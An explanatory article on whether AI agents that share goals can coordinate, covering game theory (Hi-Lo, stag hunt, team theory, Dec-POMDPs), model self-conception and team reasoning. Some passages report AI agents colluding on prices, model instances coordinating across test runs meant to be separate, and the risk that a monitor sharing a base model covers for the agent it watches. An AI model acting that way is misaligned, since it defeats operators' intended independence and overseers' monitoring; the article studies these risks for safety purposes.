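# Cooperation among AI agents without competition, and whether it requires a shared self-conception

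## What it would mean for agents to share a self-conception

Research on cooperation among AI agents examines how several AI systems succeed or fail at acting together. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Today it is usually a language model running with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The field draws mainly on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and on the philosophy of joint action. One open question is whether agents with nothing to compete over can still fail to act together, and whether it would help if they thought of themselves as a single agent.

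*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published early in 2026, describes a project that raises the question in practice. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had sixteen instances of the company's model Claude write a C compiler from scratch. An instance is one run of a model, with its own context (the text it has in view). No instance was in charge. To claim a task, an instance wrote a small text file into a shared folder. If two instances claimed the same task, the version-control software accepted only the first claim, and the second instance had to pick another task. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. But when the instances tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one giant task, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so sixteen instances did no better than one would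 have.

For the claim files to work, an instance had to believe only that the others existed and were building the same compiler, that a file in the folder meant another instance had started on that task, and that the others would respect its own files in the same way. It did not need a view on whether the others were itself. It is not obvious that such a view would have helped with the kernel. An instance that reasoned "those are me, so they will do what I do" would have correctly predicted the collision but still not have known which of them should move to another bug. Carlini got the work going again by changing the task. He had GCC, an existing compiler, build a random majority of the kernel's files, so that each instance met different bugs in the rest.

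### One self or one group

"Shared self-conception" has two meanings that are easily confused. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) defines a self-conception as a model's representation of what "I" refers to. The model identifies some object, process or collection as itself, and judges whether that thing survives a given change. In the stronger sense, agents share a self-conception when what each identifies as itself includes the others, so that each thinks "the others are me".

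The other thought is "the others and I are one group". This is group identification, and it leaves the members distinct. A footballer who calls her team "we" does not think that she and the goalkeeper are the same person. Some theorists hold that even this weaker thought matters for cooperation, because it lets an agent ask what "we" should do instead of what "I" should do, which is called team reasoning.

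The five open-weight models that Hao and Ho questioned did not hold the strong view by default. Hao and Ho told each model about a second deployment, running separately, with the same parameters, memories, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was the model itself or a different individual. Fewer than 1% of answers were "me". They then fine-tuned the models on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to. Models trained to identify with their parameters answered "me" 70% of the time, those trained to identify with their preferences did so 83% of the time, and those trained to identify with a single running process never did.

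The odd case was a version that identified with its whole model family. It answered "me" only 39% of the time, and when it didn't, it typically explained that both deployments were members of the lineage, parts of one self. This fits neither reading exactly, because it treats the deployments as distinct members, as in a group, but members of a single self. Asking only "is that you?" will therefore miss some of what a model holds about its relation to the others. The question was also hypothetical, and no model in the study had to do anything together with another instance.

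Several other things look like a shared self-conception from outside, most commonly a shared goal. But "the same goal" can mean two things. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two agents who both want a prize only one can win have symmetric preferences and are rivals, whereas teammates who win or lose together have identical preferences over outcomes. Even agents with identical preferences need not share a self-conception, just as strangers pushing a stalled car can want the same outcome without thinking of themselves as the same person. The exception is an agent that defines itself by its goal, as one of Hao and Ho's fine-tuned versions did, and so counts anything with the same objective as itself.

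Caring about the others' success changes what an agent wants, but not its conception of itself. It doesn't guarantee coordination either, since two polite people at a doorway can each wait for the other to go first.

Expecting other agents to reason as you do is a belief about correlation. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe an agent that faces another produced by the same learning algorithm and similar data. The agent may conclude that if it cooperates, the other probably will too. It can infer this without thinking of the other as the same self, and the inference could hold between complete strangers. There is evidence that instances of one model do reason alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and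 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The matching names don't show what any of the 18 thought about the others.

A common label is weaker still. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after ChatGPT became popular, later models from other companies would wrongly introduce themselves as ChatGPT, even though they shared neither its weights nor its developer.

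### Where an AI's self might end

People seldom have to ask which of these things "I" refers to, because a person has one body, one stream of experience and one set of memories, and these stay together. Douglas and colleagues argue that in AI systems they can separate. An operator can copy a model exactly, run the copies in parallel, pause them, or return a conversation to an earlier point, leaving the model with no memory of what it said after that point. They list six possible boundaries for an AI's self, and the number of selves in Carlini's project varies greatly depending on which one is used.

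| Boundary | What counts as the same self | Selves in the compiler project |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One run and its context | Nearly 2,000 over two weeks, sixteen at a time |
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training, wherever they run | One |
| Character | The pattern of behaviour that goes by the name Claude | One, or several if the special roles Carlini assigned count |
| Scaffolded system | The model with its tools, prompts and stored notes | Sixteen, or one team around a shared repository |
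| Lineage | The succession of related models | One, which also takes in the earlier Claude models that Carlini had tried |
| Collective | All simultaneous runs of the same weights | One, which also takes in every other run of the model at the time |

The number in the first row is large because Carlini's program started a new instance whenever one finished a task. Each new instance had no memory beyond the notes in the repository. An agent that reads yesterday's notes is therefore reading another agent's notes if we draw the boundary around the instance, but its own if we draw it around the weights.

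Philosophers call this the individuation problem. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defines it as the problem of determining which processes and outputs of a language model belong to the same mind, and distinguishes the problem at a single moment from the problem of persistence over time. The legal version is about whom to hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines a model that spawns seventeen instances of itself, asks whether that makes one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that rule, the compiler team looks much like one agent while the tests are separate, and less like one when its members are undoing each other's work. But if coherence is the criterion, successful coordination is part of what makes the agents one, so their being one can't explain why they coordinated.

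One way to find out how a model conceives of itself is to ask it, as Shanahan (2025) did at length with Claude in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*. At one point Claude answered that every conversation brings a new "me" into existence, distinct from the "me" of any other. Later, when pressed about a second instance, it described the pair as "two separate but equally valid expressions of Claudeness". In the first answer the self is the instance, while the second comes closer to identifying it with the character. Neither answer is good evidence of a settled view, because the conversation had opened with a prompt meant to get round the model's guardrails, and Douglas and colleagues note that many models simply follow the user's cues on such matters.

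Facts about how two systems are related also do not determine whether they share a self-conception. The online essay *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes several such facts, including whether two outputs come from the same weights, share a context, draw on a common memory, or receive a common reward in training. These can vary independently, since two copies of one model may receive opposite rewards and two different models may receive a joint one. A comment under the essay adds another sense, whether the AI itself thinks of the other as itself, if it thinks about such things at all. Only this last sense is a self-conception, and it could be right or wrong about the others.

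Douglas and colleagues expect instances of one model to be unusually good at coordinating. Their reasons are that instances can exchange information much faster than people, that their preferences are more reliably aligned, that a strategy one instance discovers is easy to copy to the rest, and that AIs could inspect one another with the tools humans are developing to inspect AIs. None of these reasons requires the instances to see themselves as a single entity.

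### Payoffs, equilibria and three ways to fail

Game theorists represent a situation like the compiler team's as a payoff table. The rows are one player's options and the columns are the other's. Each cell holds two numbers that measure how much each player wants that outcome, with the row player's payoff first. For example, two instances might face two bugs, one in the compiler's parser and one in its linker, with each instance caring only about how many bugs get fixed.

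| | Second takes the parser | Second takes the linker |
|---|---|---|
| **First takes the parser** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **First takes the linker** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose the first instance works on the parser and the second on the linker. If either one switches, the result falls from 2 to 1, so this assignment is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. In a third equilibrium, each instance flips a fair coin to choose its bug. The average result is then 1.5 whichever bug the other instance picks, so neither gains by choosing differently, and half the time they choose the same bug.

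Both instances receive the same payoff in every cell, so their interests do not conflict. They can still end up working on the same bug because the payoffs do not favour one good assignment over the other, a problem known as equilibrium selection.

Suppose the operator adds some competition by giving an extra point to an instance that fixes the parser alone. The payoffs for splitting the work become 3, 2 and 2, 3. Both instances still prefer splitting the work to colliding, but each wants the parser and has a motive to insist on it. Without the extra point, neither has that motive, but there are still two equilibria and the instances can still collide.

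The first version is a game of pure common interest, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes as one where whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the others'. The version with the extra point is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. In a purely opposed game, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so cooperation is impossible. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, counting only how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

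Having exactly the same interests is also rare, at least among people. Teammates all want to win, but each would also like to score the winning goal. Hammond and colleagues observe that it is much easier to give several AI agents exactly the same objective. They think this is most likely to happen when one person or company deploys many agents on one task, as with the compiler team.

Agents with almost identical objectives can do much worse than agents with identical ones. Conitzer and Oesterheld construct a case in which two agents jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is that overall quality plus a bonus of 4 for having chosen the lower number, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and the other then has reason to undercut it in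 turn. The same incentive exists at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is 0 and 0, where each agent gets 2 and the service is worthless. The bonus is not trivial beside a top quality of 7, but Conitzer and Oesterheld note that with a longer quality scale, the same result holds even when the agents are arbitrarily close to perfectly aligned.

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures by the kind of game. Agents miscoordinate when they all have the same objective but fall short of the best outcome. The paper uses "conflict" broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could have been improved for at least one player without making any other worse off. So when two instances collide on the parser bug, it is miscoordination if only the fixes count, but conflict if each was holding out for the extra point.

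Their own demonstration of miscoordination used two language models as drivers. They fine-tuned one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the fine-tuning. The difference between the drivers caused these failures. Carlini's instances failed because they were alike, so making agents more similar, in their habits or in their sense of who they are, will not always prevent miscoordination.

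The third failure is collusion, in which agents cooperate when someone needed them not to. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation also uses the term for agents that coordinate when their operators meant them to work independently. In one of his examples, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that should have been separate.

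Anderson worries that remedies for one failure worsen another. Training agents to defer to their peers makes them better teammates but also more willing to collude. Training them to resist manipulation by other agents may make them more committed to their own assignments and quicker to fight. A shared self-conception, if it worked as its name suggests, would presumably carry the same trade-off, because an agent that regards another as itself has less reason to fight or report it. This matters most directly when a monitor and the agent it watches share a base model. Anderson advises using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family.

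## Games in which the players want the same outcome

The two compiler instances choosing between the parser and the linker could pick the same one because both ways of splitting the work were equally good. Players who share a goal can also fail to coordinate when one outcome is clearly the best and they all know it. Explaining this first requires a more exact definition of "sharing a goal", and game theorists have several, some stricter than others.

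In an identical-payoff game, all players get the same payoff as one another in each outcome. If a is a joint choice (one action for each player) and uᵢ(a) is player i's payoff from it, then uᵢ(a) = u(a) for every player i, where the function u doesn't depend on i. The bug-fixing game without the extra point was an example.

In a common-interest game, the players rank the outcomes in the same way, but their payoffs can differ: for any players i and j and any outcomes a and b, uᵢ(a) ≥ uᵢ(b) exactly when uⱼ(a) ≥ uⱼ(b). Players with the same ranking can still disagree about gambles. Suppose two agents both prefer a finished product to a prototype and a prototype to nothing, but one values the three at 10, 4 and 0 and the other at 10, 8 and 0. An even gamble between the finished product and nothing is worth 5 to each, so the first agent would give up the prototype for that gamble and the second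 would not.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described a much broader class, potential games, in 1996. A game belongs to it if there is a single function P, the potential, such that whenever one player switches alone, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in P. For two players, with x and y as any two actions of the first and b as any action of the second:

u₁(x, b) − u₁(y, b) = P(x, b) − P(y, b)

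The same must hold when the second player switches. In an identical-payoff game, the common payoff serves as P. But the bug-fixing game in which each instance wanted the parser for itself also has a potential. P can be 1 when the instances split the work, 0 when both take the parser and −1 when both take the linker. Even the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a clash between individual and mutual benefit, has one. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A player always gains exactly 1 by defecting, so the number of defectors works as a potential. This potential is highest when both defect, which is worse for both than if both cooperate.

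A potential does guarantee that players will eventually stop switching if they take turns and each switches only when that raises its own payoff. Every switch raises P, and P can't rise forever because there are only finitely many joint choices. When the players stop, none of them can gain by switching alone, so they have reached a Nash equilibrium. Each player needs to see only what the others are currently doing, but it does have to wait its turn. If two instances are working on the same bug and both switch at once, they will end up together on the other bug.

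### The best outcome is an equilibrium, but not always the only one

When all players have identical payoffs, the best joint outcome is always a Nash equilibrium. Let u be the shared payoff and a* a joint choice that maximizes it. If player i alone switches, producing the joint choice a′, then u(a′) ≤ u(a*). Since u is also player i's own payoff, player i gains nothing by switching, and the same is true of every other player. The argument also applies to common-interest games, where all players rank the same outcome first.

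An equilibrium may not be the best outcome for the players, because the definition of an equilibrium considers only one player changing strategy at a time. Moving from a poor equilibrium to the best one may require two players to change together. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) explains that researchers who study teams call a Nash equilibrium of a team "person-by-person optimal" and reserve "team-optimal" for the best the team could do.

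The simplest example of the gap is a game called Hi-Lo. In one version, two instances write separate halves of a program, and each must pick a data format before seeing the other's half. They score 10 if both pick the new format, 1 if both pick the old one, and 0 if their choices differ.

| | Second chooses High | Second chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses High** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

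Both choosing High is an equilibrium. So is both choosing Low, since an instance that switched alone would turn 1 into 0.

In a third equilibrium, the players randomise. If the second player chooses High with probability p, the first expects 10p from High and 1 − p from Low. These are equal when p = 1/11. If each chooses High with that probability, neither can do better by changing, and each earns 10/11 on average, or about 0.91, which is less than the 1 each would get if both always chose Low. Perversely, if the prize for High rises from 10 to 99, the players in this equilibrium choose it less often, once in a hundred times, because that is now the rate that makes the other indifferent between High and Low.

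The fraction 1/11 is more useful as a threshold. A player who thinks the other will choose High more than one time in eleven should choose High. This condition is easy to meet, but a player who is sure that the other will choose Low does best by choosing Low, and two players with that belief would both be right. Even if both are rational and know the payoffs, neither can settle the matter by working out what the other will do, because each player's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. Philosophers and economists disagree about why people nevertheless find High obvious, and team reasoning is one proposed explanation.

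Learning from experience will often lead to High, but not always. Two agents that start by choosing at random will each find that High gives better results and settle on it. But if both start with a firm habit of choosing Low, they will find that the habit works, and neither gains by switching alone. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that common learning algorithms are often guaranteed to reach some equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one, and that most AI research on the subject has aimed only to find an equilibrium, whichever it is. They think builders of advanced agents need to work directly on the choice between equilibria.

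### When the best outcome is also the risky one

A player who tries for the best outcome and fails loses little in Hi-Lo, where the alternative was worth only 1, but loses more in the stag hunt. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes the story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who described hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, but who will run off after a hare if one comes within reach. In Skyrms's version, each of two hunters gets 4 for catching a stag together, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and 0 for hunting stag alone.

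| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt is not quite a common-interest game. Both hunters most want to catch the stag together, but if one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, only the stag hunter goes hungry, so they disagree about which mismatch is worse. Hammond and colleagues accept that miscoordination also happens when, as here, the players' objectives overlap heavily but aren't the same.

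Joint stag and joint hare are both equilibria. If the other hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p and hunting hare is worth 3, so hunting stag is better only when p is above 3/4. A pessimist will hunt hare, and so will a hunter who has no idea what the other will do and treats the two options as equally likely, because 4 × 1/2 is only 2. Skyrms concludes that rational hunters can reach the better equilibrium, but need "a measure of trust" to do so.

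John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two considerations in their 1988 theory of how to choose among equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it is better for the players than every other equilibrium. Risk dominance concerns how much a player stands to lose by being wrong about the other. When two players have two options each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by being the only one to leave it. A hunter who leaves the joint stag hunt drops from 4 to 3, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who leaves the joint hare hunt drops from 3 to 0, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9, and hare is risk dominant. In Hi-Lo, the products are 100 for High and 1 for Low, so High is risk dominant as well as payoff dominant.

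Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance when the two conflict, but Harsanyi later relied on risk dominance instead. A hunter has no reason to follow either rule unless the other hunter follows it too. A hunter who follows payoff dominance catches nothing if the other follows risk dominance. Agreeing on a rule for choosing equilibria is therefore itself a coordination problem, although a developer who programs both agents can solve it by giving them the same rule.

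Making the payoffs identical reduces the difficulty but does not remove it. Suppose an operator gives both hunters the total catch, so that each scores 8 for a joint stag, 6 for two hares and 3 when only one of them catches a hare. Hunting stag is now worth 8p + 3(1 − p), and hunting hare is worth 3p + 6(1 − p). Stag is the better choice when p is above 3/8, half the old threshold, so a hunter with no idea what the other will do should now hunt stag. But both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, and a hunter who expects the other to hunt hare should still do the same.

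Adding players raises the threshold again. If catching the stag requires every hunter in a group of n, and each hunter independently takes part with probability p, then any one hunter can expect all the others to take part with probability p^(n−1). With the original payoffs, this must exceed 3/4. Each hunter therefore has to be about 98% sure of each of the others in a group of sixteen, and about 99.97% sure in a group of a thousand. Skyrms notes that David Hume made the same point when he wrote that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people can't.

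Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can also turn it into a stag hunt. Skyrms considers a game in which each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another. He compares always defecting with a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again. Two trigger players expect 7.5 each in total, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. When the strategies meet, the trigger player expects 4 and the defector 7. Each strategy is therefore the best response to itself. Repetition removes the temptation to exploit a trigger player, but cooperation still requires trust, because trigger is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other will choose it with probability above 2/3.

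### Where the trust could come from

Skyrms points out that rational choice theory does little to explain how hare hunters would come to expect one another to hunt stag. He instead studies populations in which successful strategies spread. His first results are discouraging. When almost everyone hunts hare, hunting hare is the most successful strategy, so the population returns to it after small disturbances. If players occasionally change strategy by chance, the population eventually switches to hunting stag, but it also switches back, and when these chance changes are rare it spends almost all its time hunting hare. Arranging the players in a circle, so that they meet only their neighbours, leads to much the same outcome faster.

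Cooperation can spread more easily when players choose whom to meet. In a model that Skyrms built with Robin Pemantle, some agents hunt stag and others hunt hare, and they first meet at random. Each meeting makes an agent more likely to return to that partner, in proportion to the payoff. Stag hunters learn to meet other stag hunters. Hare hunters also end up meeting one another, even though they get the same payoff from any partner, presumably because the stag hunters have stopped visiting them. If agents also occasionally copy whoever is doing best, and their choice of partners adapts faster than their strategies do, the hare hunters gradually become stag hunters.

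In the model, an agent needs only to tell individual partners apart and remember the payoff from each meeting. It does not need to recognise its own kind. The stag hunters share only a habit and a record of payoffs, though to an observer they might look like a group with a common identity.

But the outcome depends on how agents revise their strategies. If each agent chooses the best response to its last partner instead of copying the most successful agent, the population splits permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters, two groups that never meet.

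### The same goal but different information

In the games so far, both players have known everything relevant except each other's choice. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner dropped this assumption in their theory of teams, set out in a 1972 book. Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information.

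Formally, the world is in some state s, which nobody needs to know in full. Member i observes part of it, ηᵢ(s), and follows a decision rule δᵢ that assigns an action, δᵢ(ηᵢ(s)), to every observation it might make. The problem is to find the set of rules, one for each member, that maximizes the expected value of the common payoff.

Suppose two agents answer alarms. When an alarm sounds, each agent is free with probability 3/4, independently of the other, and knows only whether it is free itself. The team scores 1 if exactly one agent responds and 0 otherwise. If both respond whenever they are free, the team scores 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8 on average. If the first responds whenever it is free and the second never does, the average is 3/4. If they could tell each other who was free, they would fail only when both were busy, and the average would be 15/16. Communication therefore adds 3/16 to the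 average score, so it is worth using only if it doesn't reduce the score by more than that in some other way.

The better rule here requires the two agents to behave differently. If both follow the same rule, each with its own source of randomness, they can score at most 1/2, which they reach by responding two times out of three when free. To reach 3/4, they need something that distinguishes them, and a number assigned in advance would be enough.

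*Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) analyzes a larger team, in which several factory managers each know the conditions in their own factory, and a resource manager knows the supply of a scarce material and divides it among them. All of them want the highest total output. They can communicate in a single exchange, in which the resource manager announces a price and each factory replies with the amount it would want at that price. Groves and Radner proved that this does exactly as well as having the factories send the resource manager everything they know about their own production. As the number of factories grows, the percentage loss compared with everyone knowing everything shrinks to zero. The proofs assume a particular quadratic relationship between resources and output, but they show that a team using very short messages can sometimes do nearly as well as a single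 all-knowing planner.

Groves and Radner deliberately left out why a manager would follow the rule. They pictured each manager as "a computer to be programmed to respond to specified information inputs", with one engineer writing the program for the whole system. This is closer to literally true of many instances of a model that a company deploys on one task than it was of factory managers in 1972.

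Radner also found conditions under which a team can't get stuck in a poor equilibrium. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) summarises them: when team members share an objective but act on different information, suitable convexity and regularity conditions ensure that any point that no small adjustment can improve is the best point overall. Roughly, the payoff must be shaped like one smooth hill, so that members who each climb as far as they can reach the same summit. Hi-Lo doesn't meet the conditions because it has two summits with a valley between them. The conditions fit decisions about quantities, such as how much to produce, much better than choices between incompatible formats.

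### How hard it is to plan for a team

The agents in the alarm example act only once, but agents that write software or move through a building act many times, and each agent's actions affect what the others see. The usual model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to each agent, the probability that a combination of actions leads from one state to another, what each agent is likely to observe, and one reward that all the agents share. Each agent has a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action after every possible history of its own observations. The aim is to find the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

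A conference paper by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman gives the example of two robots pushing a box. Exchanging messages takes time they could spend pushing, so a planner has to decide in advance what each robot should do between messages, when the robot can rely only on its own sensors.

The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose that each of two agents has two actions and can make one of two observations at each step. Over three steps an agent can find itself with 7 histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and the pair has 16,384. Over five steps the pair has about 4.6 billion billion, and over ten steps the number has 616 digits. Some methods avoid examining every pair of policies, but in the worst case the computation they need still grows extremely fast. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in the longer journal version of *The Complexity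 of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. The table compares it with planning for a single agent, in each case for a number of steps smaller than the number of states.

| Who acts, and on what information | Complexity of finding the best plan | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete | A computer can solve it in time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size |
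| One agent with a partial view | PSPACE-complete | It needs only a moderate amount of memory, but probably an exponential amount of time |
| Two or more agents, each with its own partial view | NEXP-complete | No method can always solve it in time that grows as a fixed power of its size, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time |

A NEXP-complete problem is among the hardest in NEXP, the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly which path to follow. Claims that a problem is hard usually rest on unproved assumptions, but mathematicians have proved that some problems in NEXP cannot be solved in polynomial time, so the hardest ones cannot be either. The agents' problem remains hard even if their observations would together reveal the exact state of the world. If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable,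 meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

The proof helps explain the difficulty. Bernstein and colleagues build a problem in which each agent learns one position on an enormous grid and must name a tile to put there, without knowing the other's position. If the positions are adjacent, the two tiles must fit together, and if they are the same, the tiles must match. The agents can be sure of never losing only if both answer from one consistent tiling of the whole grid, fixed in advance. A few dozen binary digits can specify the size of a grid with a trillion squares, so a short description of the task can require a huge number of answers to be consistent with one another.

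This result concerns worst cases and exact solutions. It does not imply that a particular team of robots or coding agents will do badly, and many practical problems have structure that makes them easier. The difficulty is that the best joint plan in a Dec-POMDP may be too hard to find. Rivalry and mistrust are not the cause, since the model has a single planner who writes every agent's policy. In Hi-Lo, by contrast, anyone can see which outcome is best, and the players can be unsure only about whether the other will choose it.

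### What the models leave out

All these calculations take the payoffs as known, and those for Hi-Lo and the stag hunt also take as given a player's belief about the other's choice. Team theory and Dec-POMDPs need no such belief because someone chooses all the rules together. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* lists the ingredients of a team problem as the members, their strategies, their information, their common objective and any communication between them. The list does not include who the members think they are. The threshold in the stag hunt is also 3/4 whether the other hunter is a stranger, an exact copy, or a machine that hunts stag at random with a fixed probability.

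Agents can therefore coordinate in these games without a shared self-conception. Two agents that know the payoffs and expect High from each other will both choose High, whatever each takes the other to be. A shared self-conception could still make a difference, because the models do not cover where the expectation comes from. Thinking "that is me over there" might raise a hunter's confidence above 3/4, but it could just as well keep it below if the hunter knows that it usually goes for the hare itself.

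The stag hunt calculation also holds fixed the probability that the other hunter will hunt stag while a hunter compares its own two options. This assumption is questionable for copies of one model, which may reason alike.

Identity can also affect how many players we count in a game. If sixteen instances count as one player, Hi-Lo becomes trivial, because one player picks all the actions. But counting them as one does not give them the same information. If every instance immediately saw everything the others saw, a planner would face the single-agent problem in the second row of the table. If their contexts stay separate, the planner faces the problem in the third row, even if all sixteen are convinced that they are the same agent.

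## Whether choosing the best joint outcome requires thinking as a group

Almost everyone who plays Hi-Lo chooses High. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) reports an experiment in which 56 Dutch students played two versions of the game. High paid ten times as much as Low in one version and only a ninth more in the other, and 54 students chose High in each.

Standard game theory does not predict this, because each player's best choice depends on the other's. This circularity remains even if the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is rational, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Both players prefer the High outcome, but best-reply reasoning (choosing whatever is best given what one expects the other to do) does not let either player infer from this preference that the other will choose High.

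### Asking what we should do

Team reasoning avoids the circle by starting from "What should we do?". In Hi-Lo the obvious answer is that both should choose High, and each player can then do her part. Gold and Sugden write this out as an argument that any member of a group could go through:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it.
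3. It is common knowledge that every member wants the group's payoff, U, to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that one combination of actions, A, gives a higher U than any other.

Therefore I should do my part of A.

In this argument, identifying with a group means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective. The reasoner must still tell herself apart from the other members to pick out her own part, so she doesn't need to think "the others are me". If the group has only one member, the argument becomes ordinary individual reasoning.

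None of the four premises is a prediction about what the other player will do, so the argument avoids the circularity. Each player can work out afterwards that the other will reach the same conclusion, but she doesn't have to assume it at the start.

Players who care about the group's payoff, as in premise 3, may still fail to cooperate if they reason as individuals. Gold and Sugden use a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 8 each and two defectors get 6 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. If both players care only about the average of their payoffs, cooperating together is worth 8 to each, defecting together 6, and anything else 5. The game then has a good equilibrium and a bad one, much like Hi-Lo, and individual reasoning can't choose between them. In Hi-Lo itself, caring about the other player makes even less difference, because the two players'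 payoffs are already the same.

### How a player comes to think "we"

The economist Michael Bacharach thought that people do not choose to reason as a team. A player sees a game through a frame, the set of concepts she uses to think about it, and she can reason as a team member only if "we" is one of those concepts. He compared this to the drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit. *Team Reasoning* (Karpus and Gold, 2016) describes two features of a game that he thought affect the frame. A game encourages "we" thinking if it has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another possible outcome, as both Hi-Lo and the prisoner's dilemma do. It discourages "we" thinking if a player could gain by double-crossing a partner who does her part, which is possible in the prisoner's dilemma but not in Hi-Lo.

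The frame may come to one player and not to the other, so Bacharach's team reasoner takes account of the probability ω that any given player thinks as "we". In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that players who think this way cooperate and all others defect. The average payoff is then

8ω² + 2 × 5ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)²,

which is more than the 6 from always defecting only when ω is above 1/2. Past that point a team reasoner cooperates, even though her partner may turn out to be exploiting her. If the payoffs were such that one cooperator and one defector did better on average than two defectors, she should cooperate even when almost sure that her partner won't.

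In Robert Sugden's version, a team reasoner is ready to do her part in the group's plan, but acts only if she has reason to believe that the other members identify with the group and reason in the same way, and that they have reason to believe the same of her. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it, but only once enough have done so. The assurance can come from a public promise or from experience. For example, someone who has often seen strangers give one another directions has grounds to think that they accept a practice of mutual help. Sugden treats team reasoning as a way of thinking that people may or may not endorse, and does not claim that rationality requires it.

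The philosopher Susan Hurley thought rationality could settle whether to reason as an individual or as part of a team. On her view, I should act as part of a team if that would achieve more of what I want than acting alone. But Karpus and Gold point out that in a prisoner's dilemma, I do best for myself by defecting while the others act as a team. They also quote Bardsley's objection that anyone who asks whether to think as "I" or as "we" is already asking as an "I".

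Players can reach the best joint outcome in Hi-Lo even if only one of them reasons as a team. Suppose the first player never thinks in terms of "we" but believes that the second does. She expects him to choose High, so her own best reply is High. They reach the same outcome even if her belief is false, provided that he chooses High for some other reason.

### Explanations that do without the group

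Perhaps payoff dominance is part of being rational, as Harsanyi and Selten held. If every rational player picks the equilibrium that is best for everyone, and all the players know this, then each expects High and replies with High. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, call the principle arbitrary because nothing in best-reply reasoning supports it. That objection is fair, but team reasoning also adds to the standard theory, and the second kind of agent it adds is a larger addition than a rule for choosing among equilibria. In its favour, team reasoning offers a reason for choosing High, while the principle only stipulates the choice.

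Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models drop the assumption that everyone is perfectly rational. In the usual version, level-0 players choose at random, and a level-1 player picks the best reply to random choice. With Hi-Lo payoffs of 10 and 1, she expects 5 from High and 1/2 from Low, so she chooses High. A level-2 player expects to meet level-1 players, or a mixture of the two lower levels, and so also chooses High. Nobody thinks as a group, and players need to believe little about each other except that the others have no strong habit of choosing Low. Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to explain play in such a transparent game by imperfect reasoning. This objection is stronger against a theory of what players ought to do than against a theory of what they actually do.

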